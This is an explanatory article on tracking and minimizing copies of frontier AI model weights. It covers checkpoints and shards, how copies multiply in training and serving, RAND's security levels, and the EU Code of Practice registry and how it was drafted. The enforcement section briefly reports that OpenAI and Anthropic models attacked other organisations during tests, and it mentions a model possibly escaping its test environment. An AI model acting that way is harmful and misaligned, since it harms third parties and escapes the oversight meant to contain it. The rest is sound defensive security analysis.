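# Inventories, lineage tracking and copy minimization for frontier model weights

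## What counts as a copy of a model's weights, and why do copies multiply?

A weight inventory lists every copy of an AI model's weights and records where each one is, who owns it, what it is for and whether anyone still uses it. Inventories help secure frontier models, the most capable models of their day, because a thief can steal a model from any copy, including one that the security team has forgotten or never knew about. Two related practices are lineage tracking, which traces how copies arise from one another, and copy minimization, which keeps their number small. All three depend on some agreement about what counts as a copy, which engineers who run large models could reasonably define in several ways.

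### Weights, checkpoints and shards

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture specifies the calculation that uses them. Anyone who has both, and enough hardware, can run the model. The size of the weights on disk is their number multiplied by the bytes each one takes. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to load weights quickly, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights. It takes up 805 GB, or about half a byte per weight, and would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

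A checkpoint is a saved state of a model, during or after training. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes the checkpoints that servers load as the files with the weights, plus the configuration and tokenizer files that the model needs to run (a tokenizer cuts text into the units the model processes). A thief who takes the whole folder therefore gets the architecture settings as well as the weights. Checkpoints from the middle of training are larger because they also hold the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to resume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint with optimizer state at about 840 GB for a model of 70 billion weights. Someone who only wants to run the model can drop the statistics and round each weight to two bytes, which reduces the copy to 140 GB.

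Engineers also split large models into pieces called shards, partly because no single accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) has enough memory for the whole model. Sharding also makes checkpoints faster to save during training, since each process can write its own shard in parallel. One shard is not a copy of the model, because it lacks most of the weights. A complete set of shards is a copy, even if it is spread across a hundred machines, so counting files is a poor way to count copies.

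A thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, a proposal for protecting weights in accelerator memory, point out that a competitor could reuse stolen weights, fine-tune them (train them further for some purpose) or sell access to them at negligible marginal cost. The thief needs no training data and no further contact with the developer. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer can't detect the theft by noticing that something is missing.

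### From training to service

Copies appear before training has finished, because a single training run holds many complete copies of the model in memory. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model developer Poolside, describes how the company trained its larger model, M.1, which has 225.8 billion weights, on 6,144 GPUs. Groups of those GPUs each held a full replica of the model, with its shards spread over the group. All replicas had to stay identical, so Poolside regularly computed hashes (short values that change if any bit changes) and compared them across replicas.

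Poolside's training jobs write checkpoints mainly to S3, Amazon's object storage service, from which any authorised machine can fetch them over the network. After a crash, one replica fetches the latest checkpoint and broadcasts it to the others, so a restart recreates the whole set of in-memory copies. Some checkpointing software stores data in more places. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small records of recent changes in the memory of the training server and its neighbours, and moves full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. A single save can also hold the weights twice, as in the test setup of *LayerCheck* (2026), where every checkpoint included an extra copy of the weights at two bytes per parameter alongside the usual training state.

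Research and evaluation create more copies of the same checkpoints. The learning-rate schedule that Poolside adopted for its smaller model, XS.2, lets researchers take one checkpoint from the middle of training and finish training it several times with different mixes of data. Each branch starts from a copy and ends in a new set of weights. Poolside also schedules evaluations automatically for every training experiment and runs them on checkpoints while training continues, which puts the unfinished model on inference servers (machines that run a model rather than train it). Researchers may well make unscheduled copies too, by copying a checkpoint they want to probe to the disk of whichever machine is free. The file stays there after the experiment ends unless someone remembers to delete it.

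Reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards, multiplies copies fastest. One set of accelerators trains the model while another runs it to produce the practice attempts, and the second set constantly needs updated weights. Poolside sends them to every inference replica after every two training steps. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 GB to six inference engines after each step. These transfers can also change the weights' format. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes moving weights at the trillion-parameter scale in 1.3 seconds from 256 training GPUs, which hold two bytes per weight, to 128 inference GPUs, which hold one. Each new set overwrites the last, so only a modest number of copies exist at once, even though a very large number are made in total.

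When training ends, the developer prepares versions for release. Poolside averaged the last ten pre-training checkpoints to get the base version of XS.2. After the later training stages, it produced three quantized versions, in which most weights take one byte or about half a byte each. Release files usually go to object storage, often in several regions so that servers on each continent can load them from nearby. The storage service commonly keeps its own replicas, which the developer doesn't see, to protect against disk failure. Backups add more copies, and a backup of a directory includes whatever people have left in it.

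The model then goes to the serving fleet. Kim and colleagues describe a typical server, where software reads the checkpoint from storage into host memory (the server's ordinary memory) and then copies it to the GPU. One start can leave the same weights in host memory, in GPU memory and on the local disk. Baseten, a company that hosts models for others, keeps weight files on each GPU server's disk after the first load so that any later start on that server can skip the network. It also runs a second cache across the machines of the cluster. Zhu and colleagues rearrange the weights once into the exact order that the accelerators use and save the result to disk as an additional file beside the original checkpoint.

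Some copies leave the developer's own systems. Anthropic's *a postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes serving the Claude models through the company's own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on AWS Trainium, NVIDIA GPU and Google TPU chips. A developer that sells installations on customers' own premises also puts weights at sites it may not be able to inspect. Jain and colleagues consider weights more exposed during serving than during training. In their account, weights in training change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed clusters, while finished weights remain unchanged for long periods on rented hardware that the developer does not physically control.

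### Who makes the copies

Few of these copies come from a deliberate human decision. Such decisions include launching the training run, approving the release version, choosing the storage regions, ordering a quantized version, and signing with a partner cloud. They tend to leave a name and a date in a ticket, contract, or configuration file. Researchers also make scratch copies deliberately, but these may leave only a line in a command history.

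Software makes most of the other copies, to save time. *60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026) describes how this happens at Runway, a company that builds video models. Each new GPU worker there used to spend minutes loading weights from cloud storage before it could serve requests. Runway deploys dozens of times a day, often without changing the weights, so its engineers now have a running GPU send its copy directly to the new one. Zhu and colleagues used the same method on a rack of connected servers and copied a model from one running server to eight more in about 0.3 seconds. At that speed, an autoscaler, the program that adds servers when demand rises, can create complete copies of a frontier-sized model before a person could read an alert about it.

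One of the earlier systems that Kim and colleagues review predicts which models users will soon request and loads their weights onto idle GPUs in advance. Removal can also be automatic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a cache in which newer data gradually pushes out old versions of a model. Because nobody deletes these versions on a set date, it is impossible to tell from the deployment record alone when the last one was gone.

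Many copies fall between the two cases. An engineer sets a checkpoint interval, a backup schedule or a scaling limit once, and software keeps making copies under that setting for months. The inventory can fall behind even if no one is careless.

Loading weights faster does not always require more copies on disk. NVIDIA's ModelExpress first looks up where a compatible copy of the weights already exists, then transfers it from GPU to GPU. If it finds none, it can stream the weights from object storage into GPU memory without writing them to the local disk. Such a tool has to track where copies are in order to be fast, and a security team wants roughly the same information.

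### Stored, in-memory and derived copies

A stored copy is a copy of the weights on disk, in object storage or in a backup. It survives a power cut, and an intruder with the right permissions can take it with ordinary file-copying tools. An in-memory copy is one that a server or accelerator holds in memory while the model runs. A derived copy is a file made from the weights that keeps most of their value, such as a quantized, fine-tuned or converted version.

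The three categories overlap because "stored" and "in-memory" describe where the weights are, while "derived" describes how they relate to the original. A quantized version in a GPU's memory, for example, is both in-memory and derived, so adding up the three totals would count it twice. The question of how many copies exist therefore needs a separate answer for each category.

The number of stored copies depends on the layer at which one counts them. The developer sees one object, but the storage service may keep several replicas of it. A cached file on a server's disk is as much a stored copy as the official release, even if no one thinks of it as one. The number of in-memory copies rises and falls with demand, so any count of them is accurate only for a moment.

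Jain and colleagues argue that in-memory copies should count. Accelerators keep weights in memory unencrypted, even on chips with confidential computing (hardware isolation meant to shut out the machine's operator), and common software arranges them so regularly that an attacker can reconstruct the model from raw memory contents alone. The paper cites an earlier attack, Hermes, which recovered a neural network without loss just by observing traffic between a server and its GPU. But these attacks require access to the hardware, the drivers or the connecting network. Copying a file is much easier, so a count that treats in-memory copies and stored files equally will be misleading.

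Before anyone can count copies, someone has to decide which derived files qualify. The rearranged file that Zhu and colleagues save to disk is as valuable to a thief as the original, yet a byte-by-byte comparison would find two different files. Loading a model can also change its size. The 805 GB checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro becomes 868 GB across four GPUs, partly because each GPU needs its own copy of certain shared weights and partly because the chips use a less compact layout. A fine-tuned version also has different weight values, and a developer may list it as a separate product. In contrast, the records of recent changes in Han and colleagues' system are not copies on their own, because they are useless without the full checkpoint they refer to.

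### An illustrative count

The numbers in this example are invented, but the sizes are realistic. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. A server with eight accelerators of 192 GB each has 1,536 GB of memory, so it can hold one full copy with about a third of the memory left for users' requests. A fleet of 80,000 accelerators is 10,000 such servers, so it holds 10,000 copies in accelerator memory alone. The developer's own list may show four stored objects, one for each storage region.

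| What one counts | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on the developer's list | One per region, four regions | 4 |
| Physical replicas of those objects | The storage service keeps three of each | 12 |
| Disk caches | Every server keeps the files after loading | 10,000 |
| Host memory | Every server keeps the copy it loaded from | 10,000 |
| Accelerator memory | One copy per server | 10,000 |

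The 12 replicas are the physical copies of the same four listed objects, so the objects aren't counted separately. The physical total is therefore 30,012, or about 7,500 copies for each listed object. Copies on research servers and in evaluation jobs, backups and partner clouds would add to that total.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. At two bytes per weight, the model needs two servers, and the accelerators hold 5,000 copies. At half a byte, two copies fit comfortably on one server, and the same hardware could hold 20,000. Host memory might hold far fewer than 10,000 copies if servers shared them. Kim and colleagues propose a memory pool from which all the servers in a cluster read one copy.

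The servers in a fleet run the same software under the same access rules, so 30,012 copies are not 30,012 separate problems. A developer could sensibly record the whole fleet as one entry, with the number of servers noted. A single checkpoint on a departed researcher's machine may deserve more attention than a thousand of those servers, since forgotten copies are a natural route for attackers.

The proposals in this field have three aims. The first is to record the copies, so that someone can say where the weights are and who is responsible for each location. The second is to trace them, so that a converted or fine-tuned file can be linked to the model, job and person it came from. The third is to reduce the number of copies and the access they give. To reduce access, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety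 plans, proposes limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own authority by having developers work through hardened interfaces instead of handling the files.

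## What do RAND's security levels say about copies of weights?

Most later proposals about copies of weights build on *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, May 2024), a report from RAND, a US policy research organisation. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and describes for each where copies may be stored and who may make them. None of the levels includes a weight inventory as such, but a developer that followed the higher ones would keep part of one.

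### How RAND built the levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published accounts of past attacks, they listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights. They included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

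The team then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. The weakest class is amateurs, and the strongest is the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most, which RAND compares to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Each security level is the protection a developer needs against the matching class, so SL3 should stop the third class, cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

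RAND warns that its levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They list measures that experts thought would roughly provide the intended protection, and a security team can achieve the same protection in other ways. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's first rules on copies appear at SL2, one of the levels on which the experts largely agreed.

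### The danger of additional copies

One of the 38 vectors is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND classes it as a way of bypassing the main security system, because a thief who finds a poorly guarded copy doesn't have to get through the defences around the official one.

RAND describes two ways such copies arise. Staff make some on purpose, as backups or for research, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them properly. Others are left behind by accident, such as old training checkpoints or a researcher's temporary copy that nobody deleted, and no one in the organisation knows they exist. Staff could register the first kind if told to, since somebody knows about each copy, but the organisation could find the second kind only by searching.

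RAND's examples come from outside AI. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. (The laptop was later found with its data intact, according to a *New York Times* headline that RAND cites.) Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment outside its production systems, and attackers exploited them. These cases show that large organisations lose track of sensitive copies, but not how often AI developers do. Weights are also much larger than most databases of personal records. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, and counts their size as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to notice.

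The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. For additional copies, the scores were as follows.

| Attacker | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 2 | 20–40% |
| Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 2 | 20–40% |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 3 | 40–60% |
| Leading state agencies, standard operations | 5 | Over 80% |
| Top state agencies, top-priority operations | 5 | Over 80% |

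A score of 5 means that a state agency has an 80% chance of using the vector in one operation to get closer to the weights, even if it then needs other attacks to steal them. RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A developer that already controls its copies should be at lower risk, but RAND gives no figures for that case. The scores are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

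Additional copies are one of only ten vectors, out of RAND's 38, on which amateurs score above 1. They also become much more useful to strong attackers. Configuration errors, another way around the main defences, get the same scores for the three weaker classes of attacker but stay at 3 for both classes of state attacker. RAND doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that strong attackers have time to search a network for stray files, since RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years.

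Repeated attempts raise the odds further. Five independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once about two times in three. But attempts against the same company are not really independent, because they all depend on whether a badly protected copy exists there. If the developer has removed every such copy, every attempt through this vector will fail.

### The rules at each level

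At SL1, a developer keeps its weights mainly with standard cloud providers and logs who accesses them. It trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company systems. SL1 sets no limit on copying, which is odd given RAND's method. Nevo and colleagues say they put measures against a vector at the lowest level where the matching attackers score above 1, and amateurs, the attackers matched to SL1, score 2 on additional copies. But they also say they adjusted the levels in discussion with experts instead of following the rule strictly.

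SL2 is the first level with real rules on copying weights. Weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices, and the servers must have access control and encryption. No one may copy the weights so that they become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". For example, a researcher would break this rule by copying a checkpoint to the bare disk of whichever machine is free.

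At SL2, RAND accepts that a developer's network may contain several untracked copies, but it applies the storage rules to those copies too. The developer must either have a mechanism that prevents people from making copies that break the rules or regularly search the network for such copies. An untracked copy is therefore acceptable if it is on a properly encrypted and access-controlled server. RAND does not specify how or how often to search. The search covers only the organisation's own network, so it could miss copies at a partner cloud or on a customer's premises.

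SL2 lets a developer choose between prevention and search, but a developer that chooses only prevention might never learn of copies that already exist. A mechanism installed today can stop new copies, but it won't find a checkpoint that someone left on a server last year, which would still break the storage rules.

SL3 is much stricter because it must protect against insiders. The weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and production may have separate copies, but employees cannot freely make more. Even authorised users must work through restricted interfaces rather than read the files directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, would not meet this rule because they need full access to the weights.

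RAND also limits how many people can access the weights at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each act of copying. The approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance, and the developer monitors and records the copying. SL3 also includes decoy copies, which are fake weights that set off an alarm when someone opens them.

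These approval rules work better for copies that people decide to make, as in RAND's examples of authorised copying, which are setting up a new data centre and duplicating a production model. An autoscaler makes new copies whenever demand rises, which can happen many times a day, so an executive could hardly approve each one. A developer would presumably have to approve a whole site or a maximum fleet size and let software make copies within that limit. RAND does not say whether the preset number includes copies in memory. Including them could raise the count from a handful to thousands.

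At SL4, the weights may be kept only in what RAND calls protected setups, which are physically separate from the outside world and have a few tightly managed connections to it. A developer can have several setups, each with its own copy. One setup may be a single device or an entire data centre, so a building with 10,000 servers running the same model could count as one. This suggests that RAND cares more about how many boundaries a developer has to defend than about how many physical copies are inside each one. RAND suspects that cloud providers' standard services could not meet the isolation rule. SL4 also adds confidential computing, when available, to protect the weights while the model runs.

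SL5 allows two kinds of storage. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects to hold training and at least part of the research. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, and the media that carry information out must have at most 1% of the capacity needed to hold the full weights. The second is a special device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and certificate authorities use to protect cryptographic keys. The device would run or fine-tune the model but would have no function for releasing the weights. Weights could leave the isolated network only on such a device.

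At SL5, RAND expects every production deployment to use these devices and says that production would need many of them, each with weights inside. SL5 protects weights by making each copy extremely hard to extract, rather than by keeping copies scarce. In 2024 RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and considered SL5 as a whole out of reach. It also left open whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another, which a developer might want when demand rises suddenly.

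### Why centralization comes first

Nevo and colleagues list centralization among their urgent priorities for frontier developers. They thought most of these priorities were achievable within about a year and that developers had not yet fully carried them out. In its discussion of SL2, RAND calls centralizing all copies "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". It does not explain why, but its rules on output limits show what the reasoning would be.

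An output limit restricts how much data can leave the place where the weights are. At SL4, the limit covers all of a protected setup's connections combined, and RAND suggests a maximum of about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For 1 TB of weights, that is 50 GB a year, so a thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to take them all. RAND recommends a wide safety margin because a thief may be satisfied with a compressed or partial copy. If 100 GB were enough, the theft would take two years, which still gives the developer time to notice.

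If a researcher has left another copy on a server outside the protected setup, with an ordinary network connection of 10 gigabits per second, the full terabyte could leave that server in less than 15 minutes. The limit on the official copy would not prevent this. This is why RAND's SL3 rule applies to "all interfaces to all copies of the weights", which a developer can only ensure if it knows where every copy is.

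The experts disagreed about output limits themselves. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The case for centralization doesn't depend on who is right, because access lists and logs also protect only the copies they cover. Cutting the number of people who can open the official weights from 500 to 20 does little if 500 people can still open a folder with last month's checkpoint.

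The instruction to centralize all copies assumes that the developer can find them. A company could move every copy it knows about into three secure locations and believe it had succeeded, while another copy remained in a fourth location that everyone had forgotten. Centralization makes future copies easier to control, but the developer also has to search for existing ones.

### Control without a register

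RAND requires developers to control how copies are made and, at SL2, to look for copies made against the rules if nothing prevents them. It does not require, at any level, a full weight inventory that records an owner, a purpose and a current status for every copy.

RAND does ask for inventories of other things. At SL2, all devices on the network must be visible and trackable. At SL3, the developer must also track all software on its devices and keep a reference copy of any software that matters to the security of the weights. The developer hashes this copy and frequently compares the software in use against the reference to catch tampering or mistakes. The same technique could help check stored copies of weights against a list, but RAND does not suggest it.

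A developer that met RAND's SL2 and SL3 requirements would already have some of the material for an inventory. SL2 requires an uneditable log of all sensitive interactions, including direct access to the weights. SL3 requires a record of each authorised act of copying. A security team could use these records to reconstruct a list of approved copies, probably with the approvers' names. SL3 also arguably requires a list in practice, since a developer can hardly stay within a preset number of copies without counting them.

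Such a list would still have gaps. It would show when a copy was made but not necessarily when it was deleted, because none of the levels requires a record of deletions. The executive who approved a copy may not be the person responsible for it two years later. The list would also omit any copy made outside the approved process, so the developer would need to compare the list with what is on its systems.

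RAND's approach is defensible for a report about theft. Encryption and isolation protect a copy whether or not anyone has recorded its purpose, and a thorough search can find a stray file without a register. A register would help more after the search, when someone has to decide whether the copy is legitimate, whom to ask about it, and whether anyone still needs it. Without an owner and a purpose on record, the easiest decision is to leave the file where it is.

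### What has followed since 2024

RAND's later work has mostly covered other topics. A follow-up report extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's design and training, and sets out 44 attack vectors and five security levels for them. A list of file locations would do little to protect these insights, since an engineer can memorize an idea and take it elsewhere. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models.

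RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, an undated guide for organisations that use AI, lists six controls on weights for the phase in which an organisation deploys a model. Four involve encryption or other cryptographic protection, one restricts access by role, and one is to store weights on secure servers instead of local devices. None of the six includes a list of copies or a limit on their number. The guide also mentions "version monitoring" as one way to protect weights, but an organisation can know which version of a model is in use without knowing where every copy is.

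*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, does not add an inventory either. Published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, it proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible. It repeats the full list of vectors, including additional copies, and calls for hardened interfaces and limits on output. It also calls for the US Department of Commerce to map the supply chains of AI hardware and software and to track individual components from manufacture to deployment, but it does not propose similar tracking for weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the 2024 report by Irregular, the AI security company which Lahav runs, uses the same 38 vectors and five levels.

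The most detailed new work comes from the SL5 Task Force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a non-profit project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs and data centre operators, are developing a roadmap and a standard for SL5. The first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adapts a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, to frontier AI. Its online edition has 43 controls and aims for protection against nation states by 2028 or 2029. This version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because they take years to plan. A developer could start a weight inventory much sooner than it could finish a new data centre, so these priorities are little evidence of how useful the task force considers an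 inventory.

The standard's section on *security architecture* does restrict "Weight Enclaves", the protected areas that hold the weights, to a single facility. Physical limits on bandwidth at the edge of an enclave are meant to prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail. Anyone who needs to send more data between enclaves than these limits allow must use encrypted physical media.

This last rule could make record-keeping easier. A full set of weights would normally exceed the limit, so a copy for another enclave would have to travel on a physical device that someone prepares, carries and receives. The developer could record the date and the person responsible at each of these steps. Copies that software makes inside an enclave would not go through them.

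## What does the law require, and what do AI developers say they do?

RAND's security levels are voluntary. Most of the large developers have signed a European Union code that includes a registry of where they store weights. This is the closest thing to a legal requirement for a weight inventory, and US law requires much less.

### The registry in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer AI models on the European market. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must adequately protect these models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, but the Act does not define what counts as adequate.

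The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Appendix 4 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which deals with theft, lists security objectives and a measure for each. For unreleased parameters (the Code's word for weights), the first objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The matching measure is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

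The measure calls for a registry of the places where weights are stored, although its objective is about copies. Listing a research server once would satisfy the wording whether the server holds one checkpoint or forty. The appendix doesn't require an owner, purpose or status for each copy, so a company could have a complete registry and still not know whom to ask about a particular file. A developer that took the objective seriously would probably record individual copies anyway.

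The measure covers stored weights, so it doesn't apply to copies in memory. A separate measure has signatories decrypt weights only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Disk caches count as storage, so in the illustrative fleet of 10,000 servers, the registry would have to cover all 10,000 machines and the four storage regions. For the cloud storage service's own replicas, the developer can probably do no more than list the service and the region.

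The appendix doesn't mention quantized, fine-tuned or converted versions. The natural reading includes them, because they contain model parameters in the ordinary sense, but a company could easily build a registry that lists only its official checkpoints.

Under the next measure, signatories control access to every device that stores weights and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, meaning those the company doesn't administer, such as an employee's own laptop. These alerts should detect someone moving a checkpoint to a private disk, but they need not go off when a researcher copies it from one company server to another, which is probably how many forgotten copies arise. If the second server isn't in the registry, the registry becomes inaccurate, and Appendix 4 contains no measure for checking it against what is actually on the systems.

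Most of the other measures protect the weights wherever they are. Signatories encrypt them in storage and in transit, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. They restrict physical access to data centres, and use confidential computing "as appropriate". At least every six months, they check which people and programs have permission to access the weights. They also limit how many people can use interfaces that the security team hasn't hardened.

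The Code gives no number for those people, whereas RAND's SL3 gives several. The Code also sets no limit on copies. A company could keep 500 stored copies in 60 places and still follow Appendix 4, as long as the registry lists all 60 places and the other measures apply there too.

Signatories can even do without a registry. Under Measure 6.2, a company that departs from a listed measure, perhaps because of how its infrastructure works, must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its Model Report. This report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One possible alternative would be a central service that releases decryption keys only to approved machines, with the service's log replacing the registry. The log would show where someone had decrypted the weights, but not where undecrypted copies were stored.

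### Who has signed, and which models the duty covers

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act's enforcement, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the registry. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

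Signatories don't have to track every model they own. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial edition of the Code by one of its drafters, gives the full text of the security commitment. The commitment exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover a model that equals the best downloadable one.

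This exemption could be hard to apply. A model may be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at finding software vulnerabilities, and the commitment doesn't explain how to weigh the two. An early training checkpoint of a frontier model could also be weaker than a downloadable model, but the exemption mentions only models. Old checkpoints are among the copies that companies most easily forget, so it matters whether a developer counts them as models. A model can also become exempt without any action by its owner, when someone releases a stronger downloadable model.

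For a model that isn't exempt, the duty lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly available or securely deletes them. A company that retires a model but keeps one backup must therefore keep protecting the backup and listing its location. To end the duty through deletion, the company would have to delete every copy, and it can be confident it has done so only if its registry is complete.

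### What the Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, notes that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission (2026) says the Code specifies the Act's requirements in more detail and makes it easier for developers to comply. EU law therefore requires adequate security, and a registry of weights is one recognised but optional way to show part of it.

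The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Arab48 notes that models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

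The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), an article on a legal news site, describes two sets of requests. One set covered the safety and security of models, including safeguards against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. (Arab48 instead reports that the 30 companies' answers were about safety and security.) Companies must reply, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the replies are insufficient. The Commission could use the same power to ask to see a weight registry, because a registry is a security measure.

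OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's information requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report. The immediate cause was attacks by both companies' models on other organisations during tests, not theft of weights. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report on the same requests, adds that the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

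The same report describes a dispute over whether the AI Act covered the incidents. Experts doubted that it did, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. The dispute also matters for weights, because developers make many copies before release, during training and evaluation. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, so signatories have promised to protect those copies. It is less certain whether the Commission could fine a company for losing track of an unreleased checkpoint.

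Staffing may matter as much as legal powers. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of the security chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Checking a registry against a company's real systems would take technical staff and extensive access. In most cases, the AI Office will presumably just read a description of the registry in a Model Report, which requires much less of both.

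### How the registry survived the drafting

The registry's status changed twice between the second draft of the Code and the final text. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, listed a registry first among seven measures that a signatory's protection of stored weights "will include". The draft applied its security measures to "all versions and copies" of unreleased weights. As a performance indicator, it proposed the percentage of copies and versions with those measures in place, with a target of 100%.

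That indicator was the number of protected copies divided by the total number of copies. It was flawed because a company can count only the copies it knows about. A company with 40 known copies, all protected, and 10 forgotten copies with no protection would report 100%, although the true figure is 80%. Unless a company searches for unregistered copies, poor records could raise its score.

Microsoft objected to the draft in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page paper that criticises "overly prescriptive expectations" for security, including those for stored weights. Microsoft asked for measures based on outcomes and on the risk each asset poses, with technical standards to fill in the details. The paper names no author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that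 Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

The paper does not single out the registry, and its complaint has a reasonable basis. A fixed list of measures can go out of date, and an early checkpoint of a small model doesn't need as much protection as a finished frontier model. But the paper's argument for relying on standards does not count against inventories, because the standards it suggests include ISO 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, which both contain inventory requirements.

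The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, moved in the direction Microsoft wanted. The registry became one of several "illustrative examples" of how to reach RAND's SL3, and companies could choose other means. The drafters said they were responding to feedback about prescriptiveness. They did not say whose feedback, and the second draft drew 336 survey responses, so the change can't be attributed to Microsoft's paper alone. In the drafting plan, the drafters also announced that they had left out the performance indicators.

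The final text partly reversed this.

| Version | Status of the registry | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of seven measures that signatories would include | In line with RAND's SL3 |
| Third draft, March 2025 | One of seven illustrative examples | At least RAND's SL3 or equivalent |
| Final text, July 2025 | A listed measure, which a company can replace only with a justified alternative | A goal that each company sets, covering at least non-state attackers and insiders |

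The registry measure thus became firmer between the third draft and the final text, even though the overall standard became looser. The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their measures against. The final appendix also drops a measure, included in both drafts, for companies to keep weights on dedicated devices that hold only equally sensitive material. An inventory is more useful without that measure, because weights may now share machines with ordinary files, where people are more likely to overlook them.

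### US laws and guidance

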